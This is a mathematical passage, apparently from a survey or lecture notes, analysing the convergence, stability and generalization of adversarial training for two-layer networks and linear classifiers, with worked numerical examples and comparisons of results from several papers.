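Pick any weights $W$ as a reference. The trainer doesn't need to know them, because only the proof uses them. Let $G_t$ be the averaged gradient at the adversarial examples of step $t$, and suppose for now that the attack is perfect. Since $W_{t+1}=W_t-\eta G_t$, expanding the square gives

$$\|W-W_{t+1}\|^2=\|W-W_t\|^2+2\eta\langle G_t,\,W-W_t\rangle+\eta^2\|G_t\|^2 .$$

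The weak convexity lemma, with $\rho=HC^2/\sqrt m$, bounds the middle term:

$$\langle G_t,\,W-W_t\rangle\ \le\ F_{\mathrm{rob}}(W)-F_{\mathrm{rob}}(W_t)+\frac\rho2\|W-W_t\|^2 .$$

No gradient is longer than $C$, which takes care of the last term. Together,

$$\|W-W_{t+1}\|^2\ \le\ (1+\eta\rho)\|W-W_t\|^2-2\eta\big(F_{\mathrm{rob}}(W_t)-F_{\mathrm{rob}}(W)\big)+\eta^2C^2 .$$

If the loss is convex, then $\rho=0$, and the inequality implies that a step moves the weights closer to the reference whenever the current loss exceeds the reference loss by more than $\eta C^2/2$. The distance can't fall below zero, so the loss can't stay well above that level throughout a long run.

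For a network, the factor $1+\eta\rho$ lets the distance grow a little at each step. To remove it, divide the inequality for step $t$ by $(1+\eta\rho)^{t+1}$ and add up the results from $t=0$ to $T$. All the intermediate distances cancel. With $k=1/(1+\eta\rho)$, this leaves

$$2\eta\sum_{t=0}^{T}k^{t+1}\big(F_{\mathrm{rob}}(W_t)-F_{\mathrm{rob}}(W)\big)\ \le\ \|W-W_0\|^2+\eta^2C^2\sum_{t=0}^{T}k^{t+1}.$$

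Suppose the width is at least $H^2C^4\eta^2(T+1)^2$, which is the same as $\eta\rho(T+1)\le1$. Then every factor $k^{t+1}$ is at least $1/e$, so the factors add up to at least $(T+1)/e$. Dividing by $2\eta$ times their sum, and choosing the best reference, gives

$$\frac{\sum_t k^{t}F_{\mathrm{rob}}(W_t)}{\sum_t k^{t}}\ \le\ \min_W\Big(F_{\mathrm{rob}}(W)+\frac{2\|W-W_0\|^2}{\eta T}\Big)+\frac{C^2\eta}{2}.$$

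The right-hand side therefore also bounds the robust loss of the best iterate. An imperfect attack adds its error $\beta$ to the bound on the best iterate.

### What the three terms cost

The first term is the robust loss of the reference network, which is why the theorem needs no assumption about the data. If no network can fit the data robustly, for instance because the same input appears with both labels, this term is large for every $W$, and so is the bound. The second term grows with the distance between the reference and starting weights and shrinks as the total step length $\eta T$ grows. The third depends only on the step size and the length of the inputs, so taking more steps does not reduce it.

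With softplus units, inputs of length at most 1, 10,000 steps and a step size of 0.01, the theorem requires 626 hidden units. The floor adds 0.005 to the bound, and a reference at distance 1 from the start adds 0.02. If that reference has a robust loss of 0.01, some iterate has a robust loss of at most 0.035.

| Steps $T$ | Step size $\eta$ | Width required | Floor | Charge at distance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
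| 10,000 | 0.01 | 626 | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 62,513 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 62,502 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 626 | 0.0005 | 0.02 |

Taking ten times as many steps at the same step size divides the distance term by ten but requires a hundred times the width. For a reference at distance $D$, the best step size is $2D/(C\sqrt T)$, which makes the floor and the distance term add up to $2CD/\sqrt T$. Reducing that sum to $\varepsilon$ takes $4C^2D^2/\varepsilon^2$ steps and about $16H^2C^4D^4/\varepsilon^2$ units. For $\varepsilon=0.02$, that is 10,000 steps and 2,500 units at distance 1, and 250,000 steps and about 1.6 million units at distance 5. The required width grows with the fourth power of the distance, as it did in Taheri and Thrampoulidis's result for ordinary training.

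The width condition only simplifies the distance charge. A version of the theorem without it has the charge

$$\frac{\rho\,\|W-W_0\|^2}{2\,(1-k^{T+1})}.$$

For the run with 626 units, the distance term is 0.0079 at distance 1, less than half the 0.02 in the simpler form. If the same network trains forever, the term falls only to 0.005. Training for longer than the width condition allows therefore doesn't weaken this bound, but it doesn't improve it much either, because the factors $k^t$ give almost no weight to iterates far beyond step $1/(\eta\rho)$, which is about 10,000 here. The distance term vanishes only if the width grows with the training time.

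### How near can a good network be?

Distance 1 is a favorable choice, because reaching a low robust loss can require moving the weights farther. A network's score on any input changes by at most $C$ times the distance its weights move. Suppose training starts from weights at which the network outputs 0 for every input, so the robust loss is 0.693. If $C=1$, a network at distance $D$ from those weights has scores of at most $D$, so its robust loss is at least $\ln(1+e^{-D})$, which is 0.313 at distance 1.

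A reference further away can have a lower loss, but its distance adds more to the bound. In the run with 10,000 steps and $\eta=0.01$, the best compromise is a distance of about 2.3. Even then the bound in its simpler form is at least 0.21, however easy the data are. That is lower than the loss of 0.693 at the starting weights, but far above $\ln2/n$, the threshold below which no allowed attack on the training set can succeed.

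Zhang and colleagues therefore stress the choice of starting weights and suggest using those of a pre-trained model. If the starting network already classifies most attacked examples correctly, a robust network at distance 1 from it is plausible, but the theorem doesn't establish that one exists. If there is no robust network near the start, the theorem is still true, but its right-hand side may be larger than the starting loss.

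### Why the floor remains

The floor comes from the term $\eta^2\|G_t\|^2$ in the expansion. In ordinary training, the descent lemma removes it. When $\eta\le1/L$, the lemma gives

$$\eta^2\|\nabla F(W_t)\|^2\ \le\ 2\eta\big(F(W_t)-F(W_{t+1})\big),$$

so the fall in the loss pays for the term at every step. The robust loss need not fall, and near a kink its gradient need not shrink either. In the two-unit network, no gradient is shorter than 0.36, even at the minimum.

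No general argument can lower the floor in the theorem, even if the loss is convex. On the convex loss $C|w|$, gradient descent with step size $\eta$ that starts at $w=\eta C/2$ moves to $-\eta C/2$ and then back, because the slope is $C$ on one side of zero and $-C$ on the other. Every iterate has a loss of exactly $\eta C^2/2$, although the minimum is 0.

For a particular network the floor may be lower. With $\eta=0.1$, the two-unit network ended up alternating between points where the loss was 0.007 above its minimum, while the theorem's floor is 0.05. Most of the difference arises because the theorem uses the upper bound $C=1$ for the gradient's length. With the actual length of 0.36, the floor would be 0.0066.

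### The best iterate, the last iterate and the average

The theorem gives almost no guarantee about the final weights, because one iterate contributes so little to the average. In the run with 626 units, the final iterate has about 1/17,000 of the total weight in the average, so its loss could be far above the average without violating the bound. A stretch of late iterates has more weight, and Zhang and colleagues show that, on average over training sets, the best iterate in the last tenth of the run has a robust training loss of at most 17 times the right-hand side, plus $\beta$. With a perfect reference at distance 1, this bound is 0.43.

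For convex losses, Beretta, Cesari and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimax Analysis of the Last Iterate of the SubGradient Method*, work out how much worse the last iterate can be than the best one. With the best constant step size, the loss of the best iterate comes within order $CD/\sqrt T$ of the minimum, where $D$ is the initial distance to a minimiser. The bound for the last iterate has an extra factor of $\sqrt{\min(d,\ln T)}$, where $d$ is the number of weights. At 10,000 steps this factor is at most about 3, ignoring constants, and Beretta and colleagues report that decreasing the step size linearly over the run removes it. So for a linear classifier, whose robust loss is convex, keeping the last weights is not very risky. The proof relies on convexity, so it does not carry over to the two-layer network.

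Averaging the weights is a third way to get a single network out of the run, and weak convexity limits how far that network's loss can exceed the average loss. Let $p_t$ be the normalised weights in the theorem's average, and $\bar W=\sum_tp_tW_t$. Because $F_{\mathrm{rob}}(W)+\frac\rho2\|W\|^2$ is convex,

$$F_{\mathrm{rob}}(\bar W)\ \le\ \sum_t p_tF_{\mathrm{rob}}(W_t)+\frac\rho2\sum_t p_t\|W_t-\bar W\|^2 .$$

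The last sum measures how widely the iterates scatter, and the distance inequality also limits this scatter. In the run with 626 units, with a reference at distance 1 whose robust loss is close to zero, the sum is at most about 2.4, so averaging adds no more than 0.012 to the bound. With averaging, the trainer doesn't have to run an attack on every saved set of weights to find the best one.

### From training loss to test loss

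To show that a low robust training loss carries over to new data, Zhang and colleagues bound the uniform argument stability, which is the largest change in the trained weights when one training example is replaced. The proof tracks the distance between the weights $W_t$ and $V_t$ of two runs whose training sets differ in one example, much as the convergence proof tracks the distance to a reference.

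On the examples that the two runs share, weak convexity implies that the gradients almost never push the runs apart:

$$\langle G(W_t)-G(V_t),\,W_t-V_t\rangle\ \ge\ -\rho\,\|W_t-V_t\|^2 .$$

But the squared distance also picks up a term $\eta^2\|G(W_t)-G(V_t)\|^2$. If the runs are on opposite sides of a kink, their gradients can differ by as much as $2C$ however close the weights are. This adds up to $4\eta^2C^2$ to the squared distance at each step, and therefore up to $2\eta C\sqrt T$ to the distance over the whole run. The example that differs has a share of only $1/n$ in the gradient. It pushes the runs apart by at most $2\eta C/n$ per step, or $2\eta CT/n$ in total. The full bound is

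$$\|W_T-V_T\|^2\ \le\ e^{1+2\eta\rho T}\Big(4C^2\eta^2(T+1)+\frac{4C^2\eta^2(T+1)^2}{n^2}+4\beta\eta(T+1)\Big).$$

Under the width condition, the exponential factor is at most $e^3\approx20$.

To get from stability to test loss, compare the two runs on the replaced example. One run trained on it and the other did not, so the difference between their losses on it is, on average, the gap between test and training loss. The robust loss on an example changes by at most $C$ times the distance between the weights, multiplied by the loss itself if that is below 1. If $\delta$ is the bound on the distance between the runs and $C\delta<1$, it follows that

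$$\mathbb E\,[\text{robust test loss}]\ \le\ \frac{1}{1-C\delta}\ \mathbb E\,[\text{robust training loss}].$$

Together with the bound on the training loss, this implies that the lowest expected robust test loss among the iterates is at most $1/(1-C\delta)$ times the expected value of the training bound.

This guarantee gives no useful bound in the worked example. With 10,000 steps, $\eta=0.01$, 626 units and 10,000 examples, $\delta$ is about 9, but the inequality requires $\delta<1$. More data won't help, because the kink term doesn't depend on $n$. Without that term, $\delta$ would be about 0.09, roughly 100 times smaller, and the test loss would be at most about 1.1 times the training loss.

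In theory, the remedy is to take many more, much smaller steps, which keeps $\eta T$ fixed while $\eta\sqrt T$ shrinks. Xing and colleagues consider $T=n^2$ and $\eta=n^{-3/2}$ for convex losses. With 10,000 examples, this means 100 million steps of size 0.000001. For the 626-unit network, $\delta$ would be about 0.13 and the test loss at most 1.15 times the training loss. Xing and colleagues call such a choice impractical, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in their slides that keeping $\eta\sqrt T$ small requires a very small learning rate.

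Zhang and colleagues also state the result as a rate. With a step size proportional to $1/(C^2\sqrt T)$, width proportional to $T$, and $T$ at most of order $n^2$ and $1/\beta^2$, the best expected robust test loss is at most

$$1.1\,L_{\mathrm{rob}}(W)+O\!\Big(\frac{C^2\|W-W_0\|^2+1}{\sqrt T}\Big)$$

for any $W$, where $L_{\mathrm{rob}}$ is the robust loss on the whole data distribution. If a robust network with almost no loss lies near the start, taking $T$ of order $n^2$ makes the test loss of order $1/n$. The constant matters, however. Keeping the factor at 1.1 requires $\eta\sqrt T$ to be about 0.01 when the width is the minimum the theorem allows, so the distance charge is roughly $200\,\|W-W_0\|^2/\sqrt T$.

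The attack's accuracy matters more for stability than for the training bound. An attack error of $\beta=C^2\eta$ contributes as much to the distance between the runs as the kinks do. At a step size of 0.000001 and $C=1$, the attack would have to come within 0.000001 of the highest loss to keep its contribution no larger than that of the kinks. For convex losses, Xing and colleagues measure the error by the distance from the returned input to a worst-case input, and find an extra term proportional to that distance times $\eta T$. *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (2025) covers convex losses when several cooperating agents share the training. Its bound grows with the size of the perturbation and with the sum of the step sizes, so long training weakens this guarantee as well.

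Using each example only once avoids the stability problem. Zhang and colleagues analyse a stochastic version of adversarial training that takes each step on a single fresh example. The current weights don't depend on the next example, so the loss on it is already an unbiased estimate of the test loss, and the distance argument applies directly:

$$\min_{0\le t\le T}\mathbb E\,L_{\mathrm{rob}}(W_t)\ \le\ L_{\mathrm{rob}}(W)+\frac{\|W-W_0\|^2}{\eta(T+1)}+\frac{C^2\eta}{2}+\beta .$$

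With the same 626 units, 10,000 steps and $\eta=0.01$, a reference at distance 1 now adds 0.01 to the bound, and the floor is 0.005. One pass over about 10,000 examples therefore has a useful guarantee on test loss, while 10,000 full gradient steps on the same number of examples do not. Repeated passes may still work better in practice, since this compares only the bounds.

### Stationary points without a nearby good network

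General theory for weakly convex losses doesn't require a good network near the start, but it gives a weaker guarantee, that some iterate is close to a nearly stationary point. To prove this, Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2018), in *Stochastic subgradient method converges at the rate $O(k^{-1/4})$*, first had to find a quantity that shrinks during training, because the loss need not approach its minimum and the subgradients at the iterates need not get shorter. In the example of $C|w|$, the slope has size $C$ at every step although the minimum is only $\eta C/2$ away.

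Their solution is to look at a nearby point. For weights $W$, let $\hat W$ minimise $F(V)+\rho\|V-W\|^2$ over all $V$. The minimum value, as a function of $W$, is the Moreau envelope of $F$, and its gradient is $2\rho(W-\hat W)$. If this gradient has length $\varepsilon$, then

- $\hat W$ is at distance $\varepsilon/(2\rho)$ from $W$,
- the loss at $\hat W$ is no higher than at $W$, and
- $F$ has a subgradient of length at most $\varepsilon$ at $\hat W$.

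The proof expands the same square as before, with the moving point $\hat W_t$ in place of a fixed reference. If the gradients have length at most $C$ and the step size is the best constant one, the average squared length of the envelope's gradient after $T$ steps is at most $4C\sqrt{\rho R/(T+1)}$, where $R$ is an upper bound on the envelope's starting value minus the minimum loss. The number of steps therefore grows as $\varepsilon^{-4}$, so halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies it by 16. *Stochastic model-based minimization of weakly convex functions* (2018) proves the same rate for a wider family of methods and interprets them as approximate descent on the envelope. A step can lower the envelope, up to a small error, while raising the loss.

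For 626 softplus units, $C=1$, a start with zero output and 10,000 steps, the bound gives $\varepsilon\approx0.058$. The nearly stationary point is then within 2.9 of some iterate. Without further information, the loss there could still be high. But the weak convexity inequality at $\hat W$ gives, for any other weights $V$,

$$F_{\mathrm{rob}}(\hat W)\ \le\ F_{\mathrm{rob}}(V)+\varepsilon\|V-\hat W\|+\frac\rho2\|V-\hat W\|^2 .$$

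With these numbers, the loss at $\hat W$ exceeds that of any network at distance 1 by at most 0.063. In a wide network, a nearly stationary point can have a high loss only if every good network is far from it. So this approach still requires a good network nearby, but near the point that training reaches rather than near the start.

The guarantee is also hard to use as a stopping rule. *A Proximal Descent Method for Minimizing Weakly Convex Optimization* (2025) points out that one generally cannot compute the length of the envelope's gradient, and that the step size depends on the number of steps, which must be chosen in advance.

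No method that uses only loss values and subgradients can improve the rate in general. Li and Pan (2026), in *Optimal Oracle Complexity for Weakly Convex Optimization*, prove that every such method, even a randomised one that sees every subgradient at each point it visits, needs at least order $\rho C^2R/\varepsilon^4$ evaluations on some weakly convex loss, where $R$ is now the initial gap in the loss itself. For smooth losses, exact gradients reduce the count to order $\varepsilon^{-2}$, so the additional factor of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ comes from the kinks in the loss and not from noise.

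Since $\rho$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt m$, quadrupling the width halves the number of steps in both the upper and the lower bound. Part of this reduction comes from a weaker requirement, because the permitted distance $\varepsilon/(2\rho)$ also doubles.

### Without weak convexity

None of these results covers ReLU networks, because their losses can have downward corners. The loss is still Lipschitz, meaning that its slope is bounded, at least while the weights stay in a bounded region, but that is not enough for the same kind of guarantee. Kornowski and Shamir (2021), in *Oracle Complexity in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization*, prove that for any method that uses only local information, there is a Lipschitz function on which all the method's iterates stay at least a fixed distance from every nearly stationary point, unless the number of steps is exponential in the dimension.

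Their function looks like a simple bowl with a steep slope almost everywhere. A narrow channel leads out of the bowl to a flat region, and the channel's share of the space approaches zero as the dimension grows. Unless a method happens to enter the channel, the values and gradients it computes contain no information about the channel's direction. Subgradient methods eventually converge to stationary points under mild conditions, but that result gives no useful bound on how long they take.

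*Complexity of Finding Stationary Points of Nonsmooth Nonconvex Functions* (2020) sets a weaker target that known methods can reach, a point where some weighted average of the gradients within distance $r$ has length at most $\varepsilon$. Such a point is called Goldstein stationary. DDi also averages gradients, but at tied worst inputs rather than at nearby weights. The known methods combine about $1/\varepsilon^2$ gradients to find a direction that lowers the loss by about $r\varepsilon$. They need about $1/(r\varepsilon)$ such decreases, for a total of order $1/(r\varepsilon^3)$ gradients whatever the dimension. Kornowski (2026), in *The Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization*, proves that this count is optimal even with exact gradients.

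A point can meet the weaker target even when none of the gradients near it is small, because those gradients can cancel when averaged. Kornowski and Shamir note that in some cases a Goldstein stationary point does not resemble a stationary point in any intuitive sense.

These methods also have to be randomised. Kornowski (2026), in *The Exponential Price of Determinism in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization*, shows that a deterministic method needs exponentially many steps in the dimension to reach even a Goldstein stationary point. Ding and Yuan (2026), in *Exponential Deterministic Query Complexity of Goldstein Stationarity*, independently prove the same and give a deterministic method with a matching exponential upper bound. For a function of 100 variables with slope at most 1 and an initial gap of 1, their lower bound for $r=1/2$ and $\varepsilon=1/8$ exceeds $10^{26}$ evaluations. If $\varepsilon$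 is more than about 71% of the largest possible slope, however, they give a deterministic method whose number of evaluations doesn't depend on the dimension.

| Loss | Target | Evaluations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | a point with gradient at most $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ |
| Weakly convex | near a point with subgradient at most $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ |
| Any Lipschitz loss | gradients within distance $r$ average to at most $\varepsilon$ | $r^{-1}\varepsilon^{-3}$ if randomised, exponential in the dimension if not |
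| Any Lipschitz loss | near a point with subgradient at most $\varepsilon$ | exponential in the dimension |

Much more can be proved when the activation is smooth. Plain deterministic adversarial training with a perfect attack then reaches the neighbourhood of a nearly stationary point at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of weights. Replacing softplus with the sharper version $\varphi_k$ to approximate ReLU multiplies $\rho$ by $k$, and the bound on the number of steps grows in proportion. The exponential lower bounds come from functions built to defeat the method, and none of these papers shows that the robust loss of a two-layer ReLU network can behave as badly.

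## Which assumptions about the data restore convergence

Whether a gradient step helps at a kink depends on where the training data lie. Take a linear model $f=wx$ with one weight, one input $x$ with label $+1$, and an attacker who may move the input by up to 1. At $w=0$ every allowed input $\tilde x$ gives the same loss, but the gradient is $-\tilde x/2$, which depends on the input.

If $x=2$, the allowed inputs run from 1 to 3. The robust loss has a kink at $w=0$, where its slope changes from $-1.5$ on the left to $-0.5$ on the right. The kink is harmless because the gradient is negative whichever input the attack returns, so the step increases $w$ and lowers the loss.

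If $x=0.5$, the allowed inputs run from $-0.5$ to $1.5$, and the two worst inputs give slopes of opposite sign, $-0.75$ at $1.5$ and $+0.25$ at $-0.5$. A gradient step from $w=0$ therefore increases $w$ if the attack returns $1.5$ and decreases it if the attack returns $-0.5$. Either step raises the loss, because $w=0$ is the minimum.

In the second case, the attacker can push the input past zero, to the side where inputs should have the other label. Most of the theorems below rule this out by assuming that the classes are further apart than the attacker can reach.

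### A linear classifier with room to spare

In several dimensions, the data have margin $\gamma$ if some unit vector $v$ satisfies $y_i\langle v,x_i\rangle\ge\gamma$ for every example. An attacker who can move each $x_i$ by a Euclidean distance of at most $\alpha$ can lower $y_i\langle v,x_i\rangle$ by at most $\alpha$. So if $\alpha<\gamma$, moving the weights along $v$ raises the signed score of every example, however the attacker perturbs it within that distance.

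Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019) use this to prove convergence in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*. They start at $w=0$, the only point where the robust loss has a kink under a Euclidean attack, and take one step of size 1 on the unperturbed inputs. This gives the weights a component of at least $\gamma/2$ along $v$. Every later step increases that component, so the weights and the straight paths between them stay away from zero. Since the robust loss is smooth away from zero, every small enough step after the first lowers it.

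For inputs of length at most 1, their limit on the step size after the first step is

$$\eta\le\Big(\frac{2\alpha}{\gamma-\alpha}+(1+\alpha)^2\Big)^{-1},$$

and with a constant step size the loss after $t$ steps is at most

$$\frac1t+\frac{1}{\eta(t-1)}\Big(\frac14+\frac{(\ln t)^2}{(\gamma-\alpha)^2}\Big).$$

This bound applies to the last iterate and tends to zero as the number of steps grows. With $\gamma=0.5$, $\alpha=0.1$ and $\eta=0.5$, it is 0.0024 after a million steps. With $\alpha=0.4$, the step size can be at most about 0.1, and the bound is still 0.19 after a million steps.

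When the data are separable with a margin, adversarial training can also find a robust classifier in far fewer steps than ordinary training. Suppose the only training example is $x=(1,0)$ with label $+1$, and training starts at $w=(0,5)$. Ordinary gradient descent never changes the second weight, so the first weight has to grow to 10.3 to reach a margin of 0.9. It grows like $\ln t$, so this takes about 30,000 steps with $\eta=1$. Adversarial training with $\alpha=0.9$ reaches that margin in seven steps, because the useless second weight increases the loss under attack and training shrinks it.

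Charles and colleagues state a stronger lower bound of $e^{c/(1-\alpha)}$ steps for ordinary training started from $(0,c)$. That cannot be right, since it would give $e^{50}$ steps here. The calculation gives roughly $e^{\alpha c/\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}}$ steps, which is still exponential in $c$.

Separable data do not make every method of training on adversarial examples converge quickly. Suppose that at each round the trainer picks any classifier that correctly labels all the adversarial examples collected so far. Charles and colleagues show that even with two training points, $\gamma v$ and $-\gamma v$, some sequences of choices can keep the margin small for a number of rounds exponential in the input dimension. Gradient steps avoid this because each one makes progress along $v$.

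The margin condition also excludes mislabelled examples. Mianjy and Arora (2023), in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, report that Zou and colleagues (2021) removed this restriction for linear classifiers and proved robust test guarantees under label noise.

### Converging without descending

Under a max-norm attack, training cannot always reach a region where the robust loss has no kinks, because the loss has a kink wherever a weight is zero. In this case, separable data guarantee convergence but do not guarantee that the loss decreases.

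A classifier with three weights shows how. Let the only example be $x=(2,\,0.1,\,0.1)$ with label $+1$, and let $\alpha=1$. The classifier $w=(1,0,0)$ gives every allowed input a score of at least 1, so the data are separable under attack. Starting from zero with $\eta=1$, and with unperturbed inputs for the first step, the robust loss runs

$$0.693,\ 0.338,\ 0.362,\ 0.228,\ 0.173,\ 0.161,\ 0.119,\ 0.124.$$

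The loss rises at the second and seventh steps. The last two coordinates of the input are smaller than the radius, so the attacker can reverse their signs, and the best value for each of the last two weights is zero. Both weights keep jumping across zero, and the loss rises when these jumps increase it by more than the change in the first weight reduces it.

Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, prove that when data stay separable under a max-norm attack, gradient descent with any constant step size drives the robust loss to zero at a rate of $1/t$, up to logarithmic factors. An earlier result for the same setting, in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019), required a step size exponentially small in the square root of the input dimension. Feng and Paudice also show that on some of these data sets the loss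 rises infinitely often as it converges, even between points where it is differentiable.

The constant in their $1/t$ rate depends on the data, and no single rate holds for all separable data sets. For any radius below 2 and any large enough number of steps $T$, they construct a data set on which no constant step size brings the loss at step $T$ below a fixed positive level. The data set is a single example with one large coordinate and $16T^4$ tiny ones. For $T=1{,}000$ that is 16 trillion coordinates, so the construction is weak evidence about typical data, though it does limit what anyone can prove from separability alone.

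### A direction that helps every allowed input

The argument for linear classifiers extends to a two-layer network if the slope of its activation never falls below some $b>0$. Leaky ReLU, which returns $u$ for positive $u$ and $bu$ for negative $u$, has this property. Let $V$ be the change of weights in which every hidden unit with a positive output weight moves along $v$ and every other unit moves against it, scaled so that $V$ has length 1. Moving in the direction $V$ changes the signed score of an allowed input $\tilde x$ at the rate

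$$y\langle v,\tilde x\rangle\cdot\frac1m\sum_{s=1}^m\varphi'(\langle w_s,\tilde x\rangle)\ \ge\ b\,(\gamma-\alpha).$$

So at any weights, one direction improves the score of every allowed input. The robust loss is still not convex, but it has no high plateau like the one that trapped the softplus network with both hidden weights at $-10$. Softplus has no such $b$ because its slope approaches zero. For ReLU, $b$ is zero, and an input that switches off every unit gives no gradient.

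A training step may still fail to lower the loss, because the update is computed without $V$ and may point in some other direction. Mianjy and Arora therefore compare two quantities, as in the classical analysis of the perceptron, an early algorithm for training linear classifiers. Let $S_t$ be the size of the logistic loss's slope at the score of the adversarial example used in step $t$. $S_t$ is at least $1/2$ when the network mislabels that example and close to zero when the network labels it correctly with high confidence.

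1. Each step moves the weights along $V$ by at least $\eta b(\gamma-\alpha)S_t$.
2. Each step increases the squared length of the weights by at most $3\eta$. For leaky ReLU, $\langle\nabla f,W\rangle=f$, so the part of the increase that depends on the current weights is $2\eta$ times the slope times the signed score. The slope shrinks quickly as the score rises, and their product never exceeds $1/3$.

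After $T$ steps from a start near zero, the weights have length at most $\sqrt{3\eta T}$, and they cannot have moved further than that along $V$. Therefore

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} S_t\ \le\ \frac{\sqrt3}{b(\gamma-\alpha)\sqrt{\eta T}} .$$

Neither step involves the attacker's change of input, the term that makes the descent lemma fail. The bound holds for any attack within the radius, strong or weak, and for networks of any width.

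If the attack is perfect, a small $S_t$ also means that few inputs can be attacked successfully. Mianjy and Arora take each step on one fresh example, so their guarantee is about test error. Suppose the attack is perfect, inputs have length at most 1, $\gamma=0.5$, $\alpha=0.1$ and $b=0.1$. Their result then implies that about 1.2 million examples are enough for some iterate to have an expected robust error of at most 10%.

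Real attacks are not perfect, and Mianjy and Arora's main theorem covers one that follows gradients. It has two peculiarities:

- *The attack maximises a reflected loss,* $-\ln(1+e^z)$, where $z$ is the signed score. Both losses fall as the score rises, so a perfect attack would return the same input for either. The difference is that the ordinary loss is nearly flat at inputs the network labels confidently and correctly, which leaves the attack little to follow, while the reflected loss is steep there.
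- *The guarantee covers a weakened robust error,* which ignores attacks that succeed only narrowly. After one rescales the weights to length 1, an attack counts only if it pushes the signed score below $-2\alpha(1-b)$. In the example this threshold is $-0.18$, on a scale where no score is larger than 1.1 in size.

This version needs on the order of $(\gamma-\alpha)^{-2}\varepsilon^{-2}$ fresh examples for a weakened error of $2\varepsilon$, or about 19 million in the example. A corollary makes the threshold arbitrarily small by shrinking the output weights, but this shrinks every score by the same factor. The threshold stays the same fraction of the largest possible score, so the corollary is not a substantive improvement.

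Mianjy and Arora concede that such data doesn't require a network, since a linear classifier would be enough. In the linear case, $b=1$, the threshold is zero and the theorem covers the full robust error.

### Two noisy clusters in high dimension

Wang and colleagues allow wrong labels and use the standard attack loss. In return they assume a great deal about the distribution. Each input is $x=\pm\mu+\xi$, where the sign is the true label, $\mu$ is the centre of the positive cluster, and $\xi$ is random noise with independent coordinates, for instance standard normal ones. The observed label is wrong with probability at most $p$. With $d$ for the input dimension, $\delta$ for the permitted chance of failure and $K$ for a large constant that they do not specify, the conditions for a smooth activation are:

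- $d\ge K n\|\mu\|^2$ and $d\ge K n^2(\ln(n/\delta)+\alpha^2)$, so there are far more dimensions than examples;
- $\|\mu\|^4\ge Kd$ and $\|\mu\|^2\ge K\ln(n/\delta)$, so the clusters are well apart;
- $\alpha\le\|\mu\|$, so the attacker cannot move a cluster centre past the origin;
- $p\le1/K$, $\eta\le1/(Kd^2)$ and $n\ge K\ln(m/\delta)$;
- starting weights with a total length of about $\eta$ or less, in pairs that cancel, so that the network outputs 0 for every input.

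The activation's slope must lie between some $b>0$ and 1, and the activation must be nearly proportional to its input, meaning that $u\varphi'(u)$ stays close to $\varphi(u)$. A smoothed leaky ReLU meets both conditions. A second version of the theorem covers ReLU and leaky ReLU, with a mild lower limit on the width and a different condition on $\mu$.

**Theorem.** Under these conditions, after enough steps and with probability at least $1-2\delta$:

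- The final robust training loss is at most any chosen $\varepsilon$, and the network gives every allowed version of every training input its observed label, right or wrong.
- The ordinary test error is at most $p+2\exp\!\big(-c\lambda n\|\mu\|^4/(K^2d)\big)$, where $c$ is a constant and $\lambda$ measures how concentrated the noise is.
- If $\alpha\le\sqrt{n/d}\,\|\mu\|^2/K$, the robust test error is at most
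$$p+2\exp\!\Big(-c\lambda\Big(\frac{\|\mu\|^2}{K}\sqrt{\frac nd}-\alpha\Big)^2\Big).$$

The restriction $\alpha\le\|\mu\|$ excludes little of interest, because Wang and colleagues also prove that no classifier has a robust test error below one half when $\alpha\ge\|\mu\|$. But the result for robust test error covers a narrower range of $\alpha$, because its condition, combined with $d\ge Kn\|\mu\|^2$, implies $\alpha\le\|\mu\|/K^{3/2}$, a small fraction of $\|\mu\|$ when $K$ is large.

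The main text of the paper presents the proof as a way to avoid a bound that grows with $\|W\|$, but the appendix proves a stronger result for this data distribution. When the random data and starting weights are typical, no step lowers the signed score of any allowed version of any training input, so the robust loss never rises from one step to the next, which is not guaranteed in general.

It holds because high-dimensional examples hardly interfere with each other. A step on one input changes the score at another by an amount that depends mainly on their inner product. With 30 examples in 10,000 dimensions, $\|\mu\|=10$, $\alpha=1$ and standard normal noise, two allowed versions of the same example have an inner product of about 9,900, so improving the score at one improves it at the other. Two different examples typically have an inner product of about 200 or less. Even if the other 29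 examples all changed the score in the wrong direction, their inner products would add up to only about 6,000, which is less than 9,900.

This comparison assumes that all the examples have about equal influence on the gradient. Wang and colleagues prove by induction that the slopes of the loss at any two adversarial examples stay within a constant factor of each other. An example whose loss is much higher than the rest has a larger slope, so its score rises faster and the gap closes. The bound also limits the influence of the mislabelled examples, since a small minority with comparable slopes cannot outweigh the majority.

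The rest of the proof resembles Mianjy and Arora's. Since the loss never rises, its final value is at most its average over the run, and at correctly labelled inputs the loss is at most twice its slope. The cluster direction $\mu/\|\mu\|$ takes the place of $v$. The length of the weights does go to infinity, but for ReLU and leaky ReLU only as fast as $\sqrt T$, so dividing by $T$ leaves a robust loss of at most

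$$\frac{30}{\|\mu\|\,b\,c_0\sqrt{\eta T}},$$

where $b$ is the activation's slope for positive inputs (1 for ReLU) and $c_0$ is a constant related to the share of active units. A smoothed leaky ReLU has a similar bound with a numerator above 30 and no $c_0$.

The guaranteed convergence is very slow. Even if $K$ were 1, the example with 10,000 dimensions would need a step size of at most $10^{-8}$. With a smoothed leaky ReLU, the bound would then guarantee a loss of 0.01 only after more than nine trillion steps.

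Training does far better than this in Wang and colleagues' experiments. They drew 100 training inputs from two Gaussian clusters, flipped 10% of the labels, and trained a ReLU network of width 1,000 for 1,000 steps of full-batch adversarial training, using projected gradient descent with 20 iterations as the attack. The network reached 100% robust training accuracy, the robust training loss went towards zero, and the robust test error settled at the noise rate of 0.1. A smaller $\|\mu\|$, a higher dimension or a larger radius relative to $\|\mu\|$ increased the robust test error, in line with the theorem.

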